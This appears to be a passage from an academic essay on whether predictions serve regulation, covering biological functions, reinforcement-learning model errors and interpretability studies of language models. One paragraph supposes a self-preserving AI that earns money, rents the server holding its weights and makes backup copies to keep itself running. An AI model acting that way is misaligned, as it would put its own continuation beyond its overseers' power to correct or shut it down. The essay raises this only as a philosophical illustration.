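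However, this doesn't tell us which of the brain's predictions are for control. Predictions that steady blood pressure and predictions that help an animal see a predator both contribute to survival, so we still need to look at the consumer of each prediction.

### Free energy and proper functions

Mann and Pain connect self-maintenance with Millikan's historical theory. They start from Karl Friston's free energy principle, according to which systems that persist by staying within a limited range of states will appear to minimise "free energy". This is a statistical quantity, not a physical one, and roughly measures how unlikely the system's present sensory states are, given its past.

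The principle applies to a system under two conditions. One is that the system has a boundary, called a Markov blanket, that separates its inside from its outside in a statistical sense. A bacterium's membrane is the standard example. If we knew the exact state of the membrane, learning about the water outside would tell us nothing more about the inside:

p(inside | membrane, water) = p(inside | membrane)

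The other condition is that the system settles into a set of states that it keeps moving through and does not leave. A bacterium does this for as long as it lives, whereas a drop of ink in water soon disperses.

Millikan's theory requires ancestors, but a single bacterium has none within its own lifetime. Mann and Pain therefore treat its earlier stages as the ancestors of its present one. When the bacterium returns to an earlier state, its present stage has the same properties as the earlier stage. The laws governing the bacterium explain the resemblance, and if the earlier stage had been different, the present one would have been different too. On their reading, the present stage is therefore a reproduction of the earlier one in Millikan's sense.

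They then ask why the later stages exist. Part of the explanation is that the earlier stages acted on their surroundings in ways that kept the bacterium within its range, while systems that did not act this way dispersed. Those effects on the surroundings are therefore proper functions. Moving south when there is danger to the north and moving north when there is danger to the south both fall under a creature's general function of getting away from danger.

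Mann and Pain illustrate the result with Swampman, a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a human being. Swampman has no history, so he has no proper functions at first, but they argue that he slowly gains them as he maintains himself. Under Cummins's definition, Swampman's heart would have the function of pumping from its first beat.

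The argument depends on whether persistence can stand in for reproduction, the same question Garson and his critics disputed in the case of the rocks. Mann and Pain concede that they are extending Millikan's notion almost as far as it can go. At worst, they say, their conclusion is that if things that merely persist can have historical functions, then systems that satisfy Friston's conditions have them. They also compare models of systems and leave open which real systems the models fit.

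The fact that a system keeps itself within a range of states, which sounds a lot like control, does not show that every prediction in it is control-oriented. In the argument, functions belong to effects on the outside world, not to each prediction inside the system. Friston's framework also includes both action and inference, which Mann and Pain suspect correspond to the two directions of fit. We therefore still have to determine which of these a particular prediction is for.

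### The brain's model of the body

In Seth and Friston's account of blood pressure, the brain's predictions fairly clearly pass the organisational test for having a function, provided that the signals descending to the reflexes really are predictions. The human body is highly differentiated, and the predictions help to maintain it if they keep the pressure high enough when a person stands up. The body in turn maintains the brain areas that make the predictions, partly by supplying them with blood.

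Cummins's steps give much the same result. We take the brain, nerves, heart and vessels as the system and keeping blood pressure steady as the capacity, then ask what the descending predictions add to what the reflexes could do without them. On Seth and Friston's account, the predictions give the reflexes their set point.

The two approaches lead to different conclusions when the brain holds a variable steady at a harmful level. Suppose the brain predicts a blood pressure far too high for a person at rest, and the reflexes keep the pressure at that level for years, damaging the arteries. Relative to the capacity to hold the pressure steady, the prediction functions perfectly. On the organisational account it is dysfunctional, because the mechanism damages the body that still maintains it. Good regulation is therefore not the same as self-maintenance, although the two usually coincide in a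 healthy animal.

Predictions in vision also pass the organisational test. Mossio and colleagues count detecting light as a function of the eyes, since much of what a sighted person does to stay alive depends on it. The same reasoning covers a visual prediction that helps someone spot a car in time. But the visual prediction helps only if there is a car, whereas a blood-pressure prediction of 90 can help even when the pressure is still 75. The organisational test explains why both predictions have functions, and we can then classify them by what their consumers do with them.

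### A language model's weights

A deployed language model's predictions don't change its own weights, whether it gives a brilliant answer or tells someone to heat the bedrooms to 50 °C. By contrast, an animal that regulates its body badly enough will die, along with the part of its brain that did the regulating.

By itself, then, the model fails the organisational test. Its predictions do not help to maintain the weights, and the weights did not come from any organisation that the model maintains. Mann and Pain's argument does not apply either, because the weights persist without having to act on their surroundings.

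A single run of the model comes slightly closer. It continues until the model produces a marker that ends its turn, so one could say that the run keeps itself going by not producing the marker. But the servers and software do nearly all the maintenance, and if the run qualified, it would be another example for Garson's list.

The result may change if we define the system more broadly. Suppose a firm sells access to the model. Customers pay because its predictions are useful, and the firm spends the money on servers to run the model and engineers to look after it. The predictions therefore help maintain an organisation that maintains the weights. The firm is also differentiated, since its engineers, salespeople and accountants keep it going in different ways. If the system includes the firm and its customers, the model seems to meet all the conditions.

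Whether it does depends on whether a firm and its customers are a self-maintaining system of the right kind. Mossio and colleagues thought their approach would probably extend to artefacts but expressly left that for later work, and their remarks about larger systems concern generations of organisms and ecological networks. A firm can also choose to retire a profitable model, or keep an unprofitable one, for reasons unrelated to the loop.

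Even if we accept the larger system, its function is something like keeping customers paying, which doesn't distinguish epistemic predictions from control-oriented ones. Some customers pay for accurate forecasts, others pay for warm bedrooms, and others may pay for flattery, but the money funds the same servers in each case. We would have to go back to the individual customer's arrangement to find out whether a prediction was steadying anything.

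Cummins's steps are more useful here because they let us start with that arrangement. In the building where the model sets the boiler, we can treat the model, script, boiler and bedrooms as the system and ask what the model's predictions add to keeping the bedrooms near 20 °C. The answer doesn't depend on whether the weights benefit. But it is specific to that building, and someone who uses the same weights to write sonnets would get a different one.

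A language model could in principle have a stake of its own. Suppose a model did paid work online, rented the server that held its weights, and would lose the server if its work got worse. Its predictions would then contribute to its survival much more directly than if a firm decided whether to keep it. It would still need separate parts that helped sustain it in different ways, such as one that managed its money and another that made backup copies. If the model predicted that its account would run out on Friday, and therefore took on more work by Thursday, that prediction would be a good candidate for having an organisational function. It would also be a good candidate for serving control if the model was trying to keep its balance near some target.

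## Testing whether the contribution is regulation

On Cummins's definition, the electronics in a weather box could have the function of warming the hall. But they give off as much heat on a mild night as on a freezing one, so they don't help return the hall to a target temperature when the weather changes it. To show that a part helps regulate something, we have to show that it helps counteract disturbances to it.

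### The disturbance test

William T. Powers, who applied control theory to psychology, devised a procedure for this called the test for the controlled variable. In his best-known demonstration, an experimenter and a volunteer hold opposite ends of two rubber bands knotted together above a dot on a whiteboard. The volunteer has agreed to keep the knot over the dot. When the experimenter pulls one end, the volunteer pulls the other way, and the knot barely moves. An onlooker who doesn't know the volunteer's task can work out what the volunteer is controlling by looking for something that the pulls should have moved but barely did.

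*The Study of Living Control Systems* reproduces Powers's diagram of the loop behind such behaviour, in which the system's output and the disturbance both act on the controlled variable.

Powers wanted to know what a person was controlling. To find out whether a predictive model contributes to the control, we can add a step in which we interfere with its predictions:

1. Name the variable and the value it is supposed to stay near.
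2. Work out how far a disturbance would move the variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance, and see whether the variable moves much less than that or comes back.
4. Remove or replace the model's predictions, apply the same disturbance, and see whether the variable now stays away.

Suppose a cold spell would push a bedroom 10 °C below its target if the boiler kept burning at its present rate. The weather box forecasts a spell that would cool the room by 9 °C. The boiler's controller adds enough heat to make up for 9 °C, so the room ends up 1 °C low. If we replace the forecast with "no change", the controller adds no extra heat and the room ends up 10 °C low. In the other house, where the box sends its forecast only to the display, the same replacement doesn't affect the bedroom's temperature, though it may lead the residents to choose the wrong coat.

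The difference is harder to see when something else does the same job. Suppose the controller also has a thermometer and adds 9 °C worth of heat for every degree the room is too cold. Without a useful forecast, the shortfall *s* settles where *s* = 10 − 9*s*, at 1 °C. With the forecast, it settles where *s* = 1 − 9*s*, at 0.1 °C. The forecast still removes nine tenths of the shortfall, but an engineer with a crude thermometer might conclude that it does nothing. To see the effect, she could disconnect the controller's thermometer during the test, or look at the first few hours, when the forecast has had an effect but the thermometer has not.

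The choice of replacement for the predictions also matters. If the boiler shuts down whenever the signal from the box stops, unplugging the box will leave the room cold even if the controller ignores the content of the forecasts. Sending "no change" avoids this problem because it keeps the signal but removes the information. We could also send last week's forecasts. If the room's temperature stays just as steady, the content of the forecasts wasn't contributing.

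The test gives a different result when the prediction is the target. On Seth and Friston's account of blood pressure, replacing a prediction of 90 with one of 80 should make the pressure return to 80 instead of 90 after a disturbance. If the variable settles at a new value when we replace a prediction, the prediction was probably acting as a set point. It was probably supplying information about the disturbance if the variable stays where the disturbance put it.

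In *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control*, Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues (2022) distinguish two easily confused kinds of error. Prediction error is the difference between the actual state and the predicted one, and control error is the difference between the actual state and the target. If a box correctly predicts that the bedroom will be 10 °C too cold, its prediction error is zero and the control error is 10 °C. They argue, for much the same reason, that building a model of the body does not by itself regulate it.

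They also describe two features of living bodies that could mislead an experimenter. Some variables can drift within a range without provoking any response, so a small disturbance may not reveal that they are regulated. The target can also change. At rest, a reflex slows the heart when blood pressure rises, but during exercise the brain adjusts this reflex so that pressure and heart rate can both rise. An experimenter who waited for a runner's blood pressure to return to its resting value might wrongly conclude that nothing was regulating it.

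### Two forecasters

Comparing the accuracy of forecasts can't replace the test, because a more accurate forecast can regulate worse. Suppose a boiler keeps a garage at 3 °C so that the water pipes don't freeze, and its controller relies on the forecast alone. Each degree by which the forecast is too warm leaves the garage a degree too cold. Over 100 winter nights, forecaster A is always 1 °C too warm, while forecaster B is exactly right on the 90 mild nights and 5 °C too warm on the 10 freezing ones. B's average error is 0.5 °C and A's is 1 °C, but B lets the garage fall to −2 °C on the freezing nights, when the pipes can freeze. With A, the garage stays at 2 °C every night.

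| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 1.0 °C | 0.5 °C |
| Coldest the garage gets | 2 °C | −2 °C |
| Nights when the pipes freeze | 0 | 10 |

B is twice as accurate as A on average but much worse for the pipes. Squaring the errors, so that large ones count for more, puts A ahead, with a mean squared error of 1 against 2.5. But a third forecaster that was 5 °C too *cold* on the ten freezing nights would get the same score as B, and it would waste some gas but never let the pipes freeze. Any measure of accuracy that treats errors that are too warm and too cold alike will give these two forecasters the same score. To distinguish them, we need to know what the boiler does with each error and what happens to the garage as a result.

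### Objective mismatch

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem in model-based reinforcement learning. Here, a program learns a model that predicts the results of each action, and a controller uses those predictions to choose the actions that should earn the most reward. Developers usually train the model for accuracy and expect good control to follow. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

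Lambert and colleagues used two simulated tasks. In cartpole, a simple case of regulation, the program moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on top of it. In half-cheetah, it makes a two-legged body run. They trained 1,000 models for cartpole and 2,400 for half-cheetah, and compared each model's accuracy with the reward its controller earned. Reward tended to rise with accuracy on data from expert runs, but showed no clear trend with accuracy across the whole range of possible situations.

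The researchers also took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making its predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on the test data went up slightly. The controller's plans looked much the same except at one moment, when a small change in the predictions led to a different push on the cart. This is close to step 4 of the disturbance test, since the researchers changed only the predictions and then watched what happened to the pole.

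Lambert and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch by weighting accuracy more heavily near the path an expert controller would take. This helped when there was little data, but it requires knowing the expert's path in advance. Models trained only on situations very close to that path did worse, because they failed once the cart strayed from it. A model for regulation has to be accurate about what happens after a disturbance, including in situations a perfect run would never reach.

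### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a model has to get right if we know how a program will use it. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function *v* gives each state a number for how good it is to be in. With a model, the program can calculate

T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

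where *r* is the reward for taking one step from state *s* under the policy, *s′* is the state that follows, γ is a discount on the future, and E is the average over what might happen. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if this calculation gives the same result with either model for every policy and value function in the set.

For example, suppose on a certain kind of night the temperature falls to −2 °C half the time and −6 °C the other half. A model that always predicts −4 °C is never right. But if each degree of cold adds the same amount to the gas bill, the model predicts the correct average bill, so it is value equivalent to a perfect model for someone who cares only about the bill. It isn't equivalent for someone whose pipes burst below −5 °C, because it predicts the pipes will never burst.

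Grimm and colleagues showed that adding policies or value functions to the set can only rule out more models, until a perfect model is the only one left. A model that serves many different purposes therefore has to be accurate in many respects, even if all those purposes are control.

They also proved that training for accuracy can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. When a model can't get everything right, it helps to know which errors the controller can tolerate. In experiments on moving between four rooms, catching a falling ball and balancing a pole, they limited the models' complexity and repeated the comparisons 30 times. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained for accuracy, and the advantage was largest when the limits were tightest.

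MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, learns a model of this kind. The model is trained to predict rewards, values and MuZero's own choices of action, but not what the board or screen will look like next. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) showed that reducing the loss in a simplified version of this training limits how far the model can depart from value equivalence.

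In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how well the training works by training 30 agents on cartpole, 30 on a spacecraft-landing game and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted rewards almost perfectly over short horizons, but their errors were larger over longer horizons and for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose.

He and colleagues then removed the learned policy that MuZero normally uses to steer its search towards promising actions. Searching with the learned model still worked to some extent in cartpole, though much less well than searching with a perfect model, and it failed completely in the other two games. So training a model to be useful for choosing actions doesn't guarantee that it will be, since the same model can help a search guided by a policy and be nearly useless without that guidance.

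### Errors that matter

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built pairs of models that resemble forecasters A and B. In their simulation, an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the situation. Six matter for the task, and the rest describe things like the position of a wandering object. They added errors to both models, all on irrelevant numbers in one and mostly on relevant numbers in the other, so that the models' total errors differed by about 1%. The agent reached the goal in 97% of runs with the first model and 37% with the second.

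Across 55 models, total error was only weakly related to success, with a rank correlation of −0.25. For error on the relevant numbers alone, the correlation was −0.84. But which numbers are relevant depends on the task. Wang and colleagues changed the task so that a colour showed which of two goals was safe. A model that often got the colour wrong, which had not mattered before, then succeeded in 82% of runs instead of 97%.

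Another of their models was trained on an agent that moved at random and rarely picked up the key. Its average errors were small, but it was badly wrong about what happens when the agent picks up the key, and the agent using it never reached the goal. Forecaster B has the same fault, because it is wrong on the few nights that matter most. Even measuring error on the relevant numbers did not reveal every failure. Among the models that had learned from data, the one with the smallest such error succeeded in only 4% of runs. Testing what happens to the outcome is therefore safer than looking for a better measure of accuracy.

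More accurate predictions may improve control only up to a point. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) gave a model of a block-pushing task five more rounds of training. The first round reduced its prediction error by 32% and raised the success rate from 90% to 94%. Across the fifteen versions they saved from then on, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. In a task of moving between two rooms, a 93% reduction in error brought no measurable improvement in success. Each evaluation used only 50 attempts, so Cheung and He could not have detected differences smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points.

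A controller can also perform badly with good predictions. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) traces some failures to planners that choose whichever action should bring the system closest to the goal, even though the goal may not be easy to reach from that state. Conversely, the agent in *VPFlow* (2026) reached its goals with a model that predicted the next state poorly but predicted values well. If a room stays cold during the disturbance test, we should check the controller before deciding that the forecasts can't contribute to regulation.

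Most of these experiments test whether a program can reach a goal, such as getting through a door, which is not regulation. They show that accuracy is a poor guide to a model's usefulness, whatever the model is used for. To show that a model is used for regulation, we still need a variable, a target for it and a disturbance, as in cartpole.

### Good regulators and their models

Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem is narrower than the claim Seth took from it, that every good regulator must be a model. According to the summary in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), a regulator that is as simple as possible among the best regulators must be a "homomorphic image" of the system, which is a simplified copy that may treat several states as one. A controller with one boiler setting for mild nights, another for cold nights and a third for freezing nights would be a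 model in this sense, even though it ignores smaller differences in temperature.

The best regulators, for Conant and Ashby, are those that minimise the entropy of the outcome:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, not how far it is from a target. A bedroom that is at 20 °C on half of all nights and 18 °C on the rest has an entropy of one bit, while a bedroom that is always at 5 °C has an entropy of zero, even though it is too cold.

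Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem does not cover good regulators that are more complex than necessary. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious objection in *General agents contain world models*. They argue that Conant and Ashby showed only that a good regulator without unnecessary complexity always responds to a given state in the same way. Such a regulator might also respond to every state in the same way, in which case it would hardly be a model of its environment.

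Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem that covers every good regulator. An observer chooses which states count as good, and the system is a good regulator if it stays within those states indefinitely from at least some starting points. The observer can then interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses.

A boiler warms a room by one degree an hour when it is on, and the room cools by one degree an hour when the boiler is off. The boiler switches off when the room reaches 21 °C and on when the room reaches 19 °C. If we check once an hour, the room is always at 19 or 20 °C when the boiler is on, and at 20 or 21 °C when it is off. An observer could therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21 °C, with each switch updating the belief correctly.

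Virgo and colleagues admit that such an interpretation can be trivial. A doorstop is good at keeping a door open, so their theorem allows an observer to credit it with a belief about the door. But the doorstop has only one state, so the belief never changes. The observer must also first choose which states count as good, and might rely on a designer's specification or a hypothesis about an animal's evolutionary history. The theorem therefore cannot be used to discover what the regulator is for.

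Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about more capable systems. They consider an agent that can pursue goals with up to *n* steps and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If an action really leads to some outcome with probability *P*, one can work out an estimate *P̂* just from the agent's choices, and the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

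The method is to give the agent pairs of goals that it can't achieve together, such as having an action succeed at most 30 times in 100 or more than 30 times. The agent's choice shows which goal is more likely to be achievable, and enough of these choices give an estimate of the probability *P*. If *P* is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent at goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value. With goals of up to 401 steps, it is within 0.05.

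Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent need not encode any such model if it only has to get the next step right. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that cannot observe their whole environment.

These theorems prove that a system that performs well has a model, so they can't show that a model is for control. Even if every good regulator had a model, many models could still regulate nothing, like the one in the box that is connected only to the display. Having a model also doesn't show that a system uses it to regulate anything. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove that a world model exists, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

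### The adaptation test

The disturbance test changes the temperature of the room. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, instead propose a test that changes what a system's actions do. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse learns to go left, this is evidence that it had been going right to get the cheese. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't have been bigger if the pipe had been wider.

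Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat fails the adaptation test, although it would have passed the disturbance test before the alteration. But if its designers had known about the alteration, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They take the same view of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the programs' policies stop changing once training ends.

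How the firm trained the weather box therefore matters again. Suppose the boiler delivers only 80% of the heat its controller requests, and the weather would cool the bedroom by 10 °C. A box trained to predict the weather will still forecast 10 °C of cooling, and the room will end up 2 °C too cold. A box trained to keep the bedroom at its target will have learned to forecast 12.5 °C, because 80% of 12.5 is 10. With a boiler that delivers all the heat requested, both kinds of training could produce the same forecasts, and both boxes would do equally well in the disturbance test. To tell them apart, we would have to know how the firm trained them or train new ones with a weaker boiler.

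The adaptation test differs slightly from finding out what a model was selected for. Selection history concerns which effects actually led the firm to keep its software, while Kenton and colleagues ask what the firm would have produced in different circumstances. The answers could differ if, for example, the firm copied a rival's software without checking what it did but would have noticed and fixed a cold bedroom. Usually, though, the same facts about training answer both questions. Someone who thinks only a model's present role matters has no reason to require the adaptation test, but then has to accept that a forecast can serve control by accident.

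Some systems can pass the adaptation test without help from their makers. The animal that learned to eat before an expected fall in blood sugar may be one. Experimenters could replace its usual food with something that tastes the same but doesn't raise blood sugar. If the animal gradually stopped eating at that hour and looked for other food, they would have observed it adapting within its own lifetime.

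## Testing for regulation inside a language model

In some ways the disturbance test is easier to run on a neural network than on a house. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can read every number inside a language model, change any of them and repeat the run as often as they like. But the numbers have no labels, so researchers can't pick out a quantity as easily as they can find the thermometer in a house. They first have to show that some pattern of activity stands for a quantity before they can ask whether anything holds that quantity steady.

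### When an internal state represents something

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, suggests that a pattern of activity represents a property of the text if:

- it carries information about the property,
- the system uses that information to perform its task, and
- it can misrepresent the property.

One of her examples is BERT, an older language model, further trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that it treated "waltzes" as a verb.

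To check for information, the researcher trains a probe, a small program that tries to read a word's part of speech from the network's activity. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the activity *h* has enough mutual information with the property *Z*:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activity. A difference between the two doesn't show that the model uses the information. Williams describes an experiment in which a probe could read the dates of events from a model's activity, and warns that such a match may be a coincidence or a by-product of another match that the model actually uses.

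To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher changes the model's internal activity so that probes predict that property less confidently but predict other properties as before. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If the change makes the two words equally likely, the model was probably using information about singular and plural. If the probabilities instead become 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the model still distinguishes singular from plural, so the change must have affected something else.

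To check for misrepresentation, the researcher changes BERT's activity so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as acceptable, the original activity misrepresented the word.

These checks need a task to define what counts as doing better or worse. Harding stipulates the task rather than deriving it from the model's training. That keeps her method neutral between theories, but it also means the method can't establish what a state is for. For example, a state that makes every forecast a degree too cold is a misrepresentation only if the task is to match the weather.

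*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) requires only that a representation support robust behaviour, even if that behaviour is unsuccessful. Someone who always held a map of Toronto the wrong way round would reliably get lost, but would still be using a map. Yetman's conditions cover only states that are supposed to fit the world, so they leave out set points.

Neither set of conditions tests for regulation, although Harding's check for use does the same job as the last step of the disturbance test.

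### Neurons that lower confidence

The language models in these experiments are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to these numbers. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons, which work on one token at a time. After the last layer, a normalisation step divides the list by its overall magnitude, and the network converts the result into logits.

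In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied last-layer neurons that had large weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. The direct effect was small because the neurons added to the residual stream in directions that contribute almost nothing when it is converted to logits. But these additions increase the residual stream's magnitude, so the normalisation step divides everything by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

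Suppose a model gives "warm", "cold" and "dark" probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. If these neurons doubled the size of the list, the logits would halve and the probabilities would become about 52%, 28% and 20%. "Warm" would still be the most likely word, but the model would be less confident. Stolfo and colleagues call these entropy neurons because they raise the entropy of the probabilities.

To test whether entropy neurons act through the normalisation step, researchers fixed each neuron at its average activity over 25,600 tokens, once letting the normalisation adjust and once holding it constant. Holding it constant made no significant difference to the effects of 100 randomly chosen neurons in the small model GPT-2. It made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of the neuron's effect.

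Repeated text provides a natural disturbance because the second occurrence of a passage is easy to predict, which makes the model much more confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 passages of 100 tokens followed by exact copies. During the copies, they kept one entropy neuron's activity from rising above its average in the originals. Entropy then fell by up to 70% compared with an ordinary run. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition also made the neuron less active, so those heads help to activate it.

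The neuron clearly opposes the rise in confidence, but the value it brings confidence back to is less clear. Even with the neuron working, entropy falls a lot during the copy, as it should, since the copy is easier to predict. If the neuron holds anything steady, it is probably the match between the model's confidence and how often the model is right. As some evidence for this, the neuron slightly increased the loss when GPT-2 was right and prevented very large losses when it was confidently wrong, such as when it predicted that "Mes" would continue as "Mesotherapy".

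The neuron also can't respond to the final probabilities, because the network calculates them after the neuron has acted. In this respect the neuron resembles a boiler that relies on a forecast and has no thermometer.

Stolfo and colleagues found a second group of neurons, which shift the token probabilities towards or away from each token's overall frequency. One neuron lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens, apparently because the model would otherwise predict them more often than they occur. Entropy is only a proxy for confidence, however, and the effects varied between models.

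### Later layers that compensate

McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it had produced on other prompts. If the later layers' outputs had not changed, the logit of the model's preferred token would have fallen by the disabled layer's direct contribution. When they disabled attention in the middle layers, changes in later layers offset about 70% of that drop.

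Some of this came from a later attention layer that raised the logit more than before, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. The rest came from later neurons that still lowered the logit, but by less than before.

The second change may only look like repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) describe a case in which one part adds to a logit and a later part subtracts 70% of what the first part added. If the first part adds 1, the net effect is 0.3. Removing the first part also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The network seems to have repaired most of the damage, but the later part was already cancelling most of the first part's contribution before the removal. The apparent repair is also exactly proportional to the loss, so compensation that grows with the damage does not show that anything is regulating the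 logit.

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from several models and ran the models on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. The models compensated to some degree for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed.

Part of the compensation came from the normalisation step. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and the remaining logits grow. If *S* and *S′* are the divisors before and after the removal, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution, then

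Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 15, the head had contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.3 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Normalisation has offset more than half of the drop, although no other head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they consider this figure rough.

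This is a side effect of dividing by the size of the list. The normalisation step responds in the same way to anything that shrinks the list, whether or not the answer has got worse. Entropy neurons use the same division, but they change their activity when the text repeats, and preventing that change alters the model's confidence.

Redundancy doesn't require compensation. If either of two radiators could heat a bedroom alone, removing one makes little difference, even if the other gives off only as much heat as before. The Hydra effect is more than this kind of redundancy because the later attention layer's contribution increases.

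Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first one to do it also removes the signal that the job needs doing. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head takes over. They found that some heads contributed less when their own output was added to their input, which fits this idea. However, the heads that detect repetition did not seem to have replacements. A backup head of this kind would respond to a job left undone, which is a simple form of control, but it would not hold the logit at any particular value.

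### Corrections in an undamaged network

Language models don't lose layers in ordinary use, so studying self-repair may teach us little about how they normally work. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in undamaged networks. In five of the seven model families they studied, many layers partly reversed what the previous layer had just added. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

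They then scaled one layer's contribution to between zero and twice its normal size. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. When they removed the contribution completely, some layers began to add part of what was missing.

Patrawala and colleagues also calculated how a layer would respond to small pushes in different directions. If the layer adds λ times the push, 1 + λ times the push remains. In the directions that mattered most to the previous layer's contribution, λ was often near −1, which nearly cancels the push, or near 0.5, which increases it by about half. Where λ is near −1, the layer passes the disturbance test, because the push would have remained in the residual stream without that layer.

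But the layer may be eliminating wrong guesses rather than regulating anything. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several possibilities and the next removes those that don't fit. For the last three digits of "1,808,202", a layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer, with more information about the rest of the number, might keep only "million". They did not test this hypothesis directly, but if it is right, the network holds some quantities near zero only because they represent wrong answers.

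### Rhymes chosen in advance

Researchers at Anthropic studied how a Claude model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit", and the researchers found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before it had written any of that line. The line ended in "habit" when they suppressed this feature, and in "green" when they added a feature for "green" instead.

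This resembles changing a set point, because the line ended with whichever word the researchers had put in place. However, they did not test whether the model could still reach its chosen word after a disturbance. They could test this by leaving the "rabbit" feature alone, inserting some awkward words halfway through the line, and checking whether the model changed the rest of the line so that it still ended with "rabbit".

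Results from smaller models suggest that it might not. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models choose the earlier words in a line to suit its rhyme, and found that the models seldom did. They steered the models towards a new rhyme at the end of the first line. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for rhymes in ordinary runs. They also removed the last word of each line and asked the model to predict a word with the new rhyme. The model did about as well after the original line as after the line written under steering.

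*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports no sign of advance planning in still smaller models. Across 8,640 lines of verse, changing features at the end of the first line did not redirect the rhyme, but the same changes did redirect it when made just before the rhyming word. The models' small size may explain this, since Anthropic's model is hundreds of times larger. A plan could also take a form that these interventions don't detect, and even the Anthropic team found features for the planned word in only about half of its poems.

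Two other papers offer ways to settle such disagreements. *Where's the Plan?* counts a site in the network as causally active in planning only if replacing its activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme substantially changes the output. This is a version of Harding's distinction between carrying information and using it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) proposes simpler measures of planning and applies them to question answering as well as rhyming.

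### Returning to the topic

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, ran an experiment much closer to a full disturbance test. They asked models to explain how to do various things and added an unrelated feature at every token of the answer. In one case, the question was about probability and the feature was about body positions. Llama-3.3-70B began by discussing standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability, although the researchers were still adding the feature. The new explanation included a stray reference to a law of optics.

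Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B started again and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 trials, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. The models never started again in 7,892 trials without the added features. But McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a model that returned to the topic without comment.

They also identified 26 features whose activity tended to change when an answer didn't match its question. Setting these features to zero reduced the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, but zeroing comparable random features did not reduce it. The 26 features therefore seem to contribute to recovery, but most recoveries happened without them.

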